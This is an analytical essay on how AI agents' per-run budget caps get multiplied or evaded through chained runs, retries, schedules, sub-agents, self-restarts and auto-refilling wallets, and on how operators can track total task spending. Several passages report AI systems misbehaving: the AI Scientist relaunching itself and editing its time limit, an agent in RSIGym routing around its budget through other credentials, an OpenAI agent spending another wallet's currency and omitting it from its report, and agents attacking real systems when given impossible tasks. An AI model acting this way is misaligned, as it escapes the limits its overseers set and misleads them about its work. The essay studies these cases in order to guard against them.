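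These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. The agent may misread the same error message every time. The chance of success also varies between tasks, and the average doesn't show this. Suppose half of a company's tasks have p = 0.2 and the other half are impossible under the cap, however many times the agent tries. The average is still 0.1, but ten attempts at each task would solve about 45 per cent of them, not 65. After ten failures on one task, there is a 90 per cent chance that it belongs to the impossible half, so the next $5 has about a 2 per cent chance of success.

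For this reason, researchers usually calculate the success rate for each problem before averaging across problems. *Spark* (2026), which trains agents for long tasks, does this by using 32 attempts at each problem to estimate the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

Attempts can also influence one another through the state they pass on. CORAL, one of the systems Zhang and colleagues compared with their own, resumes each agent's old conversation after a restart. They report that on one task its agents made their last improvement after 231 million tokens but kept running until the total reached a billion. The agents repeatedly decided that their solutions were optimal, and 98 per cent of the last 1,500 sessions used no tools. If those sessions had been independent attempts, each with even a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have made progress. But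 each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop, and mostly it made the same decision again.

### Larger budgets and more attempts

The chance p also depends on the cap, since a run can't succeed if it ends before the agent finishes. In *Odysseys* (2026), a set of long web-browsing tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5 per cent perfectly within 100 steps and 76.5 per cent within 200. If every run that reached 200 steps had eventually succeeded, the total would have been about 86 per cent. The remaining tasks failed for other reasons, such as the agent collecting all the information but never writing the report.

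Each increase in budget usually helps less than the one before. *DeskCraft* (2026), which tests agents on professional desktop software, found that Kimi K2.6 completed 17.0 per cent of the tasks within 25 steps and 34.3 per cent within 100. Its success rate reached 35.7 per cent at 181 steps and, with up to 300 steps allowed, did not rise after step 200. In *SWE-Shift* (2026), coding agents had to continue after something changed in their workspace. Each doubling of the token budget up to 4 million raised the success rate by between 0.79 and 2.67 percentage points, but going from 4 million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points in total.

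The budget at which the gains fade varies widely. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that it was only about 150,000 tokens for one model on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. Someone who picks a cap without checking where the gains fade could easily set it so low that it stops good work, or so high that it mostly allows waste.

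Extra rounds of revision follow a similar pattern. In *ProgramGym* (2026), an agent reproduced existing programs, and the share of tests its versions passed rose from 43.49 per cent with one round to 54.13 with three and 56.25 with five. The first two extra rounds added over 10 points and the next two about 2.

Dividing a fixed number of tokens among several sessions can work better than using them all in one. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a single session did best when the budget was small. With 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one by 264 points on an Elo scale, the kind of rating used in chess, and beat ten short sessions by 355. On the usual Elo scale, a 264-point lead means winning about 82 per cent of comparisons.

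*SEAR* (2026), which has agents write and improve programs for robots, compares one two-hour session with the best of three fresh 40-minute attempts. For some models, the best short attempt scored 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than the long session. Other models usually needed more than 40 minutes to reach their first success, and splitting the time lowered their scores by 5 to 24 points. Splitting helped when a short attempt gave the model enough time to succeed once.

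So a developer may use several runs for good reasons unrelated to getting around a cap. The number of runs alone doesn't show whether a task is out of control.

### What deleting the work would cost

Deleting all carried state would prevent chaining, but also a lot of useful work. The billing company would have to raise its cap to cover the whole migration in one run, and a single bad run could then waste far more money. Carlini's agents would have had to write the whole compiler, which cost $20,000, in one session, when the average session cost about $10.

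When a computer ran out of memory, the crash would also destroy work that MemMux could have saved. People would lose the Git history and progress notes they use to review what an agent did, and these matter most when an agent has worked for hours without supervision.

A company could try a milder rule that deletes only the notes and logs and keeps the files. KC and Budathoki's results suggest that the work would still continue in many cases, and that the company would pay more for it. Their Qwen agents solved 46.4 per cent of the tasks with the files alone, but used more than twice as many prompt tokens as with a summary.

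A limit can hold even when runs pass a lot of state on to later runs. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, every system kept its results from one session to the next. The researchers counted tokens outside the agents, across all their sessions, and stopped the whole effort when the total reached the budget.

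## Retries, schedules and sub-agents that multiply a budget

One system launched every session in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but in an ordinary company several programs may launch runs. A scheduler starts a job, a queue resubmits it after an error, and the agent starts helpers. Each program follows a sensible rule, but often nothing tracks their total spending. The billing company can then spend many times $5 on one task without anyone there deciding to.

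### Retries at several layers

Software retries failed operations because many failures are brief, but retries multiply when several layers of a system make them independently. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a web page, the server it contacts and a second server behind that one, each of which makes up to four attempts. One click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on a database that is already overloaded.

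Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers with "three retries" each, which multiply the load on a database by 243. That is 3⁵, so Amazon must be counting three tries per layer, including the first. Three retries after a first try, as in Google's example, would multiply the load by 4⁵, or 1,024. Anyone who sets a retry limit on agent runs should check whether the limit includes the first try.

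Both companies are writing about servers, but the multiplication works the same way for agents. If the layers allow a₁, a₂ and so on up to a_L attempts, the maximum number of runs is

a₁ × a₂ × … × a_L.

Suppose the program that launches the billing agent retries a failed run, a job queue retries that program, and a build pipeline retries the job. With four attempts at each layer, the company could pay for 64 runs. At $5 each they would cost $320, or $345.60 if every run overshot by 40 cents.

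Only retries that start a new run multiply the cap. When the agent's software resends a failed model request, the same run continues under the same counter. If one of the three layers only resent requests, there would be at most 16 runs and $80 of nominal budget. But the counter can still miss some spending. *Token Budgets* points out that a response that breaks off partway may never deliver its final usage report, although the provider can still charge for the tokens. When the software then retries, its total may omit part of what the first attempt cost.

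The maximum of 64 is rare when failures are occasional. If each run fails independently with probability f and all the layers stop at the first success, the average number of runs is the same sum as for independent restarts, ended after 64 terms:

1 + f + f² + … + f⁶³ = (1 − f⁶⁴)/(1 − f)

for f below 1. When f is 1, every term is 1 and the sum is 64.

| Chance that a run fails | Average runs | Average cost at $5 a run |
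|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | $5.56 |
| 50% | 2 | $10 |
| 90% | 10 | $50 |
| 99% | 47 | $237 |
| 100% | 64 | $320 |

Testing the retry settings against a flaky network will produce something like the first row, while an exhausted budget can produce the last. If a $12 job loses its files between attempts, the company spends $320 without getting a result. If the files survive, the retries become a chain, and the same setting silently allows a $12 task under a $5 cap.

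Google advises engineers to separate errors worth retrying from permanent ones, and to consider whether a given layer needs to retry. Amazon generally retries at a single point in the stack for operations that use few resources. If an orchestrator reported "budget exhausted" as a distinct result instead of a generic failure, the layers above it could follow Google's advice.

Other standard remedies work less well for agent budgets, because they protect servers from too much load at once. Amazon's clients wait longer after each failure, which gives an overloaded database time to recover. Waiting doesn't make an agent's next run cheaper, and 64 runs at $5 each still cost $320 when spread over a week. Google also suggests a retry budget, for example 60 retries a minute for one server process. Applied to $5 runs, that limit would allow $300 of spending a minute, with no cap on the total.

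Retries can repeat actions as well as costs. Amazon warns that an operation may have taken effect even if the caller saw a timeout. If the billing agent emails corrected invoices to 200 customers and then reaches its cap, the next attempt may email them again. Amazon's answer is to design operations so that repeating them has no further effect, which is possible for many database changes but harder for emails.

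### Scheduled and triggered runs

A schedule can act as a retry rule with no maximum. If the billing agent starts every night, can't finish within $5 and keeps no files, it will fail every night until somebody notices. A year of this costs $1,825. With up to four attempts a night, the agent could run 1,460 times in a year and cost $7,300.

Runs triggered by events are harder to predict because their number depends on how busy other people are. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, observes that a person typing prompts sends roughly one every few minutes. An agent that reviews each proposed code change is not held to that pace, and TrueFoundry says ordinary traffic can trigger it hundreds of times an hour. That figure is a vendor's claim, not a measurement, but it is plausible for a large engineering team.

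In this situation the per-run cap may never take effect. Suppose a normal review costs 25 cents and the team triggers 200 an hour. The company spends $50 an hour, or $400 in an eight-hour day, while each run uses only 5 per cent of a $5 cap. Lowering the cap to $1 would not reduce the spending, because each run would still cost less than the cap.

An agent's own output can also be an event. If a review agent fixes what it finds and submits the fix as a new change, that change may trigger another review. Let m be the average number of new runs that each run triggers. One outside event then leads to an expected

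1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

runs when m is less than 1. If half of all reviews lead to another, m is 0.5 and the average is two runs. At 0.9 it is ten. At 1 or above the expected number has no limit, and a small change in the agent's instructions could move m across that line. A developer who tells the agent to fix style problems as well as bugs may be thinking only about code quality.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes a related problem, "unbounded consumption", in its 2026 list for applications built on language models. It rose to sixth place from tenth in the 2025 list, according to SC Media. OWASP describes sessions in which the cost of a turn climbs from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn as the conversation grows. Each request "stays individually within budget", so none triggers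 a rate limit, but many concurrent or long-lived sessions together cost hundreds of dollars.

OWASP's point is about limits on requests, and a spending cap on each session would catch some of this spending. If the cost per turn rose evenly, 100 turns would cost about $25 in total, and a $5 cap would stop the session at about turn 45. But a session cap doesn't limit the total across sessions. Forty sessions that each stop at $5 would cost $200 without any of them exceeding the cap.

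### Sub-agents with allowances of their own

Giving every helper a fresh $5 multiplies the budget, as in the earlier example where two levels of helpers turned $5 into $65. Developers can do this by accident if they write the helper's allowance into the code as a fixed number.

Web engineers have made the same mistake with time limits. In an example from Google, server A gives server B ten seconds to answer a request. After eight seconds, B sends a request to server C. B should give C the remaining two seconds, but a programmer has hard-coded a limit of 20. C starts work five seconds later with 15 seconds left on its own limit, although A's request has already timed out. Google's remedy is to pass the original deadline along with every request, so that no server keeps working after it expires.

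If a coding agent has spent $4 of its $5 and launches a helper with a fixed $5 allowance, it repeats B's error, and the task can now cost $9. Passing down only the remaining $1 fixes this when there is one helper. Several servers can share a deadline because time passes for all of them at once, but three helpers that are each told $1 remains can spend $3 between them. The agent therefore has to divide the dollar or have them all draw on one account.

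Google also recommends passing cancellations down, so that servers stop working on a request nobody needs. Without an equivalent for agents, a parent can reach its $5 cap and log a clean stop while sub-agents it launched as separate runs keep spending.

Material that an agent reads from outside can also multiply its tasks. Forcepoint, a security company, simulated a research agent consulting a source rigged to keep suggesting more topics. SC Media reports that with no limit on calls or research depth, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With both limits and a "circuit breaker" that halts a run when its tasks multiply too fast, it made one call and spent $0.02.

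This is a vendor's demonstration, and the numbers mean less than they seem to. Forcepoint chose both the price of two cents a call and the maximum of 500 calls, so the $10 is just one multiplied by the other. It used a simulated lookup instead of a live website, and says it has not seen this attack in the real world. It also switched on all three protections together, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. An agent that stops after one call has probably not done much research. The demonstration does show clearly how an agent that follows up every lead can lose control of its workload.

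Forcepoint's agent did all this in one run, where a cap on calls could stop it. If an agent started a separate run for each new topic, every run could stay below its limit while the number of topics kept growing.

All these multipliers can apply to the same task. Suppose a manager schedules the billing job every week, a platform engineer allows four attempts at any failed job, and a developer lets the agent launch three helpers with $5 each. The yearly maximum is

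52 weeks × 4 attempts × 4 budgets × $5 = $4,160.

Each of these people made a defensible choice and may believe that the $5 cap covers it. Nobody approved $4,160, and that figure isn't in any of the three configuration files.

### Account caps and balances that refill themselves

When nothing tracks a task's total spending, the last protection may be a limit on the whole account. Companies often set a monthly cap on a team or on an API key, the credential that identifies their software to a model provider. Microsoft argues that such a cap cannot stop a runaway agent, because the total it relies on is known only after the overspending run has finished. Forcepoint, however, recommends hard spending caps on each key.

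The two are partly talking about different caps. A cap that only triggers a report at the end of the month doesn't stop any spending. If the provider refuses requests once a key reaches its limit, the cap does bound the total, however many runs share the key. But that limit has to be high enough for everyone's normal work. With a team cap of $2,000, the billing task could make 400 runs at $5 each before the provider refused anything, and the refusal would then stop the team's other agents too.

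A prepaid balance works in a similar way, and it is one of the few limits that adds up runs without any special software, since every run on the account draws on the same money. *Token Budgets* mentions ATXP, a payment service whose gateway rejects an agent's requests when its wallet is empty. Automatic refilling removes that protection. If a wallet starts with S dollars and adds R dollars each time it runs out, then after k refills the account can have spent up to

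S + kR.

The displayed amount never exceeds the larger of S and R. If k has no maximum, the only limit on total spending is the credit card's.

*This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in *Fortune* in August 2026, is the source of a widely repeated story about such a wallet. In an interview, Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, said he had set his wallet to add $1,000 whenever it was empty. At dinner he checked his usage dashboard and found that a weekend of coding had cost him $1,000. Many of his employees have limits and need approval to exceed them, but he had not set one for himself.

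Jenkins was directing the agent's work from his phone, and he told Lichtenberg that part of the waste came from his habit of replying "more of that" until the project had gone in a direction he didn't want. He also blamed the agent's mistakes and his choice of expensive models. The refill didn't cause the spending, but it removed the point at which running out of credit would have made him decide whether to continue. For the billing company, each refill would pay for another 200 runs without anyone approving them.

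### Reported overruns in 21 projects

It is hard to say how often any of this happens. Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, compiled the catalog in *Token Budgets* from public reports on GitHub, where developers share code and discuss its faults. From agent projects that at least 1,000 users had starred, Khan kept the 21 that offered a budget setting or had a report whose title mentioned runaway costs. Khan then searched their reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway".

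The search produced 167 candidates. Khan kept the 110 that described a loss, explained how the failure worked, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed incidents and the other 47 as supplementary: 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a missing budget feature and five borderline cases.

A second person, Zahid Hussain, labelled the reports without seeing Khan's labels. There were four: a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, behaviour the maintainers considered inherent, and a feature request. The two agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, a few of them for entries that Khan later renumbered. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of such agreement, corrects for chance:

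κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected if both people had assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Here p_o is 0.894 and p_e is about 0.35, so κ is 0.837, which is high.

That figure is better evidence for the four labels than for the count of 63. In the published data, 82 entries carry one of the two bug labels, and Khan made a further judgement to arrive at 63 confirmed incidents. No single column records that judgement, so an outsider can't easily check it.

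Khan also sorted the entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Missing or wrong cost figures | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget mechanism | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to other agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings silently ignored | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

These counts cover all 110 entries, including the feature requests. Agreement on the mechanisms was only moderate (κ = 0.44), partly because many failures involve more than one. Khan calls the grouping exploratory, and the counts are not good evidence that retry loops are more than twice as common as delegation failures.

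The catalog shows that overruns recur across independent projects, but not how common they are, because Khan chose projects and reports partly for signs of the problem. Khan also checked 20 popular agent projects, chosen without searching for budget terms, and found likely cases in 12 of them, though only one person classified them. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the company WitnessAI in which 68 per cent of US companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. The survey comes closer to measuring prevalence, but projects can go over budget for many reasons unrelated to how their runs are counted.

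The retry-loop entries are also weaker evidence about orchestrators than you would expect from their number, because several of the clearest happened inside a single run or session. In one, users of Claude Code reported that compaction reset the available context to only 4 to 6 per cent, so the conversation soon filled up and the software compacted it again. A user with the same kind of loop spent $235 in four days. The overspending came from resetting conversation space, not a spending counter, so a dollar cap that kept counting through compaction would have stopped the loop.

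In another entry, a developer using Mastra, a framework for building agents, had set a limit of 127,000 tokens on the conversation. Mastra applied the limit when it first loaded the agent's memory but not before later model calls in the same loop, so the conversation could grow past it. A maintainer closed the report because the software was working as designed.

Khan describes the 11 delegation entries as cases in which several sub-agents check a shared budget at the same moment and all find enough money in it. At least two of the entries don't seem to fit that description. In one, a session of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, made 123 calls to Anthropic's Opus model in 16 minutes and cost $4.85. OpenClaw had no spending cap, and its maintainers declined to add one, but a $5 per-session cap would not have stopped that session. A scheduler running such sessions back to back could fit 90 into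 a day and spend $436.50 without any session reaching the cap.

The other concerns Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which limits how many sub-agents a session may have. A user reported that Codex did not free all the sub-agent slots between turns and refused to start new sub-agents from the fourth round of work onward. A slot should become available again when its sub-agent closes, but money stays spent, so an orchestrator that tracks both needs a different rule for each.

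## Restarts chosen by the agent or its operator

A retry rule starts the next run whether or not the task is worth more money. An agent or a person can consider this first and may still decide to exceed the cap. The agent may do so because it was told to finish the job, and the person because the job looks nearly done.

### What an agent needs to restart itself

An agent can't act after its run ends, so to restart itself it has to arrange the next run beforehand. This requires three things. The agent needs a way to launch or schedule runs, and command-line access is often enough. The new run needs credentials that a provider will accept and bill. It also needs the goal, which the agent can pass on directly or a saved file can contain. The billing agent's notes, for example, list 50 files still to convert, so they include the goal as well as the progress.

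An agent can do all this without meaning to deceive anyone. If it has a tool that starts runs and has been told to finish the migration, using the tool is an obvious way to obey. Often nobody has told it whether the $5 limit applies to the run or to the whole job, and people at the company may disagree about that.

At least one published prompt contains instructions close to this. *Scientist World* (2026) includes instructions for an agent that reproduces research results with no human in the loop. The agent reads the logs, edits the code, and then either submits the next job or, "if finished", signals that it is done. These steps don't include stopping with the work incomplete, so an agent that follows them will keep submitting jobs until it succeeds or something outside the prompt stops it.

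An agent may also carry on because it has no working way to stop. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a security exercise in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target, making the task impossible. After eight failed attempts to exit, the agent looked for other ways to complete the exercise. It then attacked a real organisation's computer, apparently believing the machine was part of the exercise.

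Instructions can have the same effect. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account in Russian, reports that in October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop. The agents then probed a real website for confidential data. The website's owner could not confirm which models took part, so this is weak evidence about any particular model.

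### The AI Scientist

The standard example of an agent relaunching itself comes from a system that Sakana AI, a Japanese company, developed with academic researchers to devise machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that in one run the system wrote experiment code that launched the system again, and the number of processes grew out of control until a person stepped in. In some other cases, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

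The relaunch is poor evidence of an agent seeking a fresh budget. The researchers present it as a side effect of running the system's code with minimal sandboxing (isolation from the rest of the computer), and they don't suggest that the system was trying to get more time or money. The edited time limit is stronger evidence, because the system did try to get more time. But as far as anyone has reported, nobody had told it to leave the limit alone, and an agent whose job is to make code work may treat a time limit in that code like any other setting. The simple remedy is to keep the limit somewhere the agent can't edit.

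*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case among 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised researchers. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune worked on both papers, so the retelling is not independent confirmation. A collection of striking anecdotes also can't show how often such things happen.

### Agents that went past other limits

There is still little evidence of agents restarting themselves to get a fresh budget. In the closest documented cases from 2026, agents got past a limit in some other way.

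One of them concerns a budget directly. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents $500 a run to improve a smaller model. A central service checked and recorded what each agent spent on training and testing, but the agent's own thinking was billed separately. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found that it could reach other models through the separately billed access, and it confirmed that doing so left its $500 untouched. It made 15 successful requests, costing about six cents. A second AI agent monitoring the run reported this to the researchers, who stopped the run and excluded it from their results.

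The amount was trivial, and the agent wasn't short of money, since the run had only just started. Meng and colleagues report results from 41 other runs and describe no second case. The case still shows that a budget covers only the credentials connected to it. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent that can edit its own software, closes this gap by keeping credentials out of the agent's container. It also has a session budget as well as a per-run cap, and stops launching new agents when the session budget runs out.

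Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* describes another agent, an internal OpenAI model that had to deploy software on a test network but had no test currency for the fees. It paid them with currency from someone else's wallet. The currency had no real value, and the model had considered whether using it was ethical before going ahead. But it left the episode out of its final report, which makes it harder to conclude that the model was innocently following instructions.

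Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts a further set of incidents into four kinds, none of which involves restarting to get a fresh budget. In one kind, Claude got around limits in its web-fetching tool. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

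In a related test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured whether they went beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging for capped agents, because a $12 job under a $5 cap is also impossible unless the agent exceeds its authority. But the test was about scope, not money, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

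Some agents that seem to restart themselves are only resuming earlier work. In *AI agent triggered itself when I was at lunch*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that an agent had started working on its own. A reply explained that Cursor does not start agents by itself, but that an interrupted session can resume when the computer wakes from sleep or reconnects to the network. The user could not check what had happened because the chat showed no times.

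### Why one more run looks cheap

When the billing agent stops at its cap, the developer can see 40 converted files and 50 old ones. The total spent on the job may not appear anywhere, because each run has its own log and the provider's invoice may arrive weeks later and cover the whole company. *Token Budgets* notes that attempts costing a few cents each can add up to thousands of dollars before an operator notices. So the developer compares the price of one more $5 run with the value of a finished migration, and the run seems cheap.

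Money already spent is a sunk cost, meaning that no decision can recover it, so it shouldn't affect whether to continue. If finishing the job is worth V, the next run costs c and it has a chance p of finishing, another attempt is worthwhile when

pV > c.

Past spending doesn't appear in this rule, but past failures should affect p. Take the earlier example in which half of a company's tasks have a 20 per cent chance of success per attempt and the other half are impossible. Suppose that finishing a task is worth $60 and each attempt starts from nothing:

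| Failures so far | Chance that the next run succeeds | Value of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $6.00 |
| 1 | 8.9% | $5.33 |
| 2 | 7.8% | $4.68 |
| 5 | 4.9% | $2.96 |
| 10 | 1.9% | $1.16 |

The company should stop after two failures, when it has spent $10. A developer who looks at each run on its own will keep using the average 10 per cent chance of success, value the next run at $6, and approve another $5 every time. The developer's mistake is forgetting the earlier failures, which is easy when each new run starts with an empty log. This is different from the sunk cost fallacy.

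A chain is different because the earlier runs have completed part of the work. If 80 of the 90 files are done, another $5 may well be worth paying, even if the company would never have agreed to the total at the start. But this depends on an estimate of the remaining work, which can be wrong repeatedly. If an agent reports ten times that it needs one more run, the company can see each $5 payment as sensible and still spend $50.

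### An agent that approves its own extension

Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tested how a language model makes this decision. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has an interest in the answer. Ramp Labs gave GPT-5.4 software to repair, an initial budget of 50,000 tokens per task, and a running count of the tokens it had used. Across more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Ramp Labs also added a tool for requesting more tokens, which agents never used in over 5,000 turns.

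The researchers then made the agent choose, when its budget ran out, between extending the budget and ending the work. It chose to continue 97 per cent of the time when the prompt presented continuing as the default, and 79 per cent of the time when the prompt presented the options neutrally. The wording alone changed the result by 18 percentage points, although it gave the agent no information about whether the repair would succeed.

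The experiment can't show that this is a sunk-cost effect. Measuring such an effect requires comparing choices that differ only in how much has already gone into the work, and every agent here had used the same 50,000 tokens. A simpler explanation is that the agents had instructions to finish the task, and stopping meant failing it.

In a second test, a separate model that had done none of the work made the decision. It saw a snapshot of the project for each of 100 tasks, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens. Approving scored 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, while denying always scored ½, so the best policy was to approve when the chance of success was above one half. Six models made the right choice between 49 and 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would get 50. The accuracy figures in Ramp Labs' table imply that all six approved between 53 and 59 per cent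 of the tasks, which doesn't support its claim that four of them approved in almost every case.

That is well below 79 per cent, but the tasks and the scoring also changed, so the lack of a stake in the work may not be the reason. When the researchers supplied the true chance of success for each task, all six models chose correctly every time. They could do the arithmetic but couldn't judge from the state of the work whether it would succeed.

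Ramp Labs tested models, so its figures don't show how often a person would continue. But an operator also has to estimate p, often with less information than the models had, because their snapshot included the tokens used so far. The result on wording is a reason to look closely at any product that asks a person whether to extend a budget and highlights "continue".

### How closely people watch

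The best data on supervision comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which measures how long Claude Code worked in late 2025 and early 2026 before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

People check individual actions less as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of stretches compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

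That strategy works best for problems that people can see. People most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or correct it (32 per cent of cases), and in 17 per cent of cases Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Cost isn't listed separately among the common reasons, though some interruptions over cost may fall within that 17 per cent. The operator of a task that makes steady progress through 30 capped runs might have no reason to interrupt any of them.

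The study includes little about restarts. Anthropic can follow a session in Claude Code, but it can't reliably connect separate requests from customers who build their own agents. In the study, 73 per cent of those customers' tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude made these classifications. They describe single actions, so a person could be involved in every action without knowing what the whole task has cost.

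Some products aim to interrupt people less. In Cursor's Auto-review mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions, and the company reports in early figures that only about 7 per cent of chats in this mode interrupt the user even once. This is consistent with a classifier being able to handle most risky steps, but fewer interruptions also give people fewer chances to notice the bill.

Cognizant (2026), a consulting company that sells software for controlling AI costs, surveyed 250 leaders who manage technology spending at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Of these, 97 per cent had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, though even a slight overrun would count, and 36 per cent reported a material effect on their budget or operations. Only 46 per cent had a defined point at which a person steps in for most of their workflows, and 32 per cent had automatic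 breakers for loops and retries. At many of the other companies, whoever happens to notice an overrun may decide whether the session continues.

### Good reasons to start again

Restarting is sometimes the right choice, for example after a crash that may have had nothing to do with the run's budget. But recovery doesn't need a full new allowance. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a defence against attacks that make agents waste resources, permits at most three recovery attempts in a run and sets aside 10 per cent of the total token budget for them. On a $5 budget, that would be 50 cents instead of another $5.

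The cap may also be too low for the job. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) tested a model called Flash-Next on building simulations with a cap of 115,000 output tokens. It passed 1 of 48 runs, because it used up the cap before writing anything. Another attempt at the same cap would have been very unlikely to succeed, so an operator would do better to raise the cap than to repeat the run. But the researchers caution that reaching the cap doesn't prove the cap was the problem, since the model may also be using its tools badly.

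Checking whether the job is already done can prevent a needless restart. In one part of the same study, 4 of 24 runs reached the cap with a working simulation already saved. When the researchers gave the agent a notice about its budget, this happened in none of 16 runs, and only 2 of the 16 stopped at the cap, compared with 10 of 24 without the notice. These samples are small. Ramp Labs saw no benefit from a running count, so such notices may help only with some models or tasks.

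Researchers sometimes rerun capped work to see what the cap prevented. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their own abilities into cheap programs, using up to 5 million tokens a run. The budget ended 21 of the 60 runs early. The researchers repeated all 21 without that cutoff, with the other settings unchanged, and reported the new results alongside the old. Some agents improved substantially, but most agents' programs still fell short for reasons other than the budget. One agent had declared the task complete with only part of the answers and almost 4.95 million tokens left, so a larger budget would not have helped it.

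A bad first approach is the hardest reason for restarting to verify. The billing agent that misread an error message may do better from a clean start, but an operator can claim the same when nothing has changed. A new instruction, a different model or a note about the failed approach gives the claim some support.

### Telling an ordinary restart from evasion

Intent is hard to observe. A developer recovering from a crash and a developer who wants another $5 may press the same button. Records can still separate many of the cases:

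| What to check | Suggests an ordinary restart | Suggests evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Why the last run ended | A crash or outage, with an error to match | It reached its cap, and nobody recorded another reason |
| Earlier spending | The new run's record includes it or links to it | The record starts at zero and mentions no earlier run |
| What changed | The cap, instructions, model or approach | Only the counter |
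| Access | The new run uses the account assigned to the task | It uses an account or credential meant for something else |
| The final report | It covers every attempt | It covers only the last one |

A single sign in the right-hand column is weak evidence of deliberate evasion. A badly written retry rule can produce the first three by accident, though the limit has failed in that case too. The sign in the access row is stronger evidence, because ordinary recovery rarely needs someone else's credentials.

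The records have to come from outside the run. OpenAI's agent reported its job done without mentioning the borrowed currency, and the Cursor user couldn't reconstruct events from a chat without timestamps. In RSIGym, the services recorded each agent's work independently of the agent's reports. But the requests that bypassed the budget also bypassed the service meant to handle them, and the researchers learned of them because a separate monitor read the agent's actions as they happened.

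## Deciding which runs share one budget

To limit a whole task, a company needs a rule for which runs belong to it. The rule groups runs by a key, which is something they share, such as a session number or the person who launched them. The software adds up the usage of all runs with the same key and compares the total with the cumulative budget.

Suppose the billing company's records for one week show five runs:

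1. On Monday, a developer starts the library migration under a ticket, an entry in the company's list of jobs. The run stops at its $5 cap.
2. Before stopping, it gives its notes on refunds to a helper, which it launches as a separate run under the same ticket. The helper also spends $5.
3. On Tuesday, a colleague opens the same folder and has a new run continue from the notes, without mentioning the ticket. That costs $5.
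4. On Wednesday, the first developer discards everything and starts the migration again under the original ticket, for another $5.
5. On Thursday, the same developer has an agent correct some text on the website for $1.

The first four runs served the migration, so it cost $20. None of the six obvious keys produces that figure:

| Key | Runs grouped with the first | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
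| Session identifier | None | $5 | Misses the helper, the colleague's run and the fresh start |
| Parent run | 2 | $10 | Misses the colleague's run and the fresh start |
| Ticket | 2, 4 | $15 | Misses the colleague's run |
| Output reused as input | 2, 3 | $15 | Misses the fresh start |
| Person or credential | 2, 4, 5 | $16 | Misses the colleague's run and includes the website |
| Organisation | 2, 3, 4, 5 | $21 | Includes the website |

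The organisation's total is off by only $1 because the company did almost nothing else that week. Normally it would include everyone's work. The ticket's total is also close, but it depends on people using tickets correctly. A developer can forget the ticket or open a second one for the same job, and a ticket called "billing maintenance" could put a year of unrelated repairs on one budget.

### Identifiers that the caller chooses

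LiteLLM is a gateway, software that passes requests from agents to model providers and tracks their cost. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a cap on each session, with example limits of $5 and 25 model calls. The program that makes a request labels it with a session identifier. LiteLLM checks the session's total before each call, adds the cost after each successful one, and refuses further calls once the session is over its budget. The session in the sample error message had spent $5.0032.

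This approach is weak because the calling program makes up the identifier. LiteLLM can refuse a request that has no identifier, but that setting only checks that one is present. If the billing agent's software labels its first run "migration-1" and its second "migration-2", each run gets its own $5 budget. A similar setting requires an identifier for calls to sub-agents, but the caller could again supply a new one.

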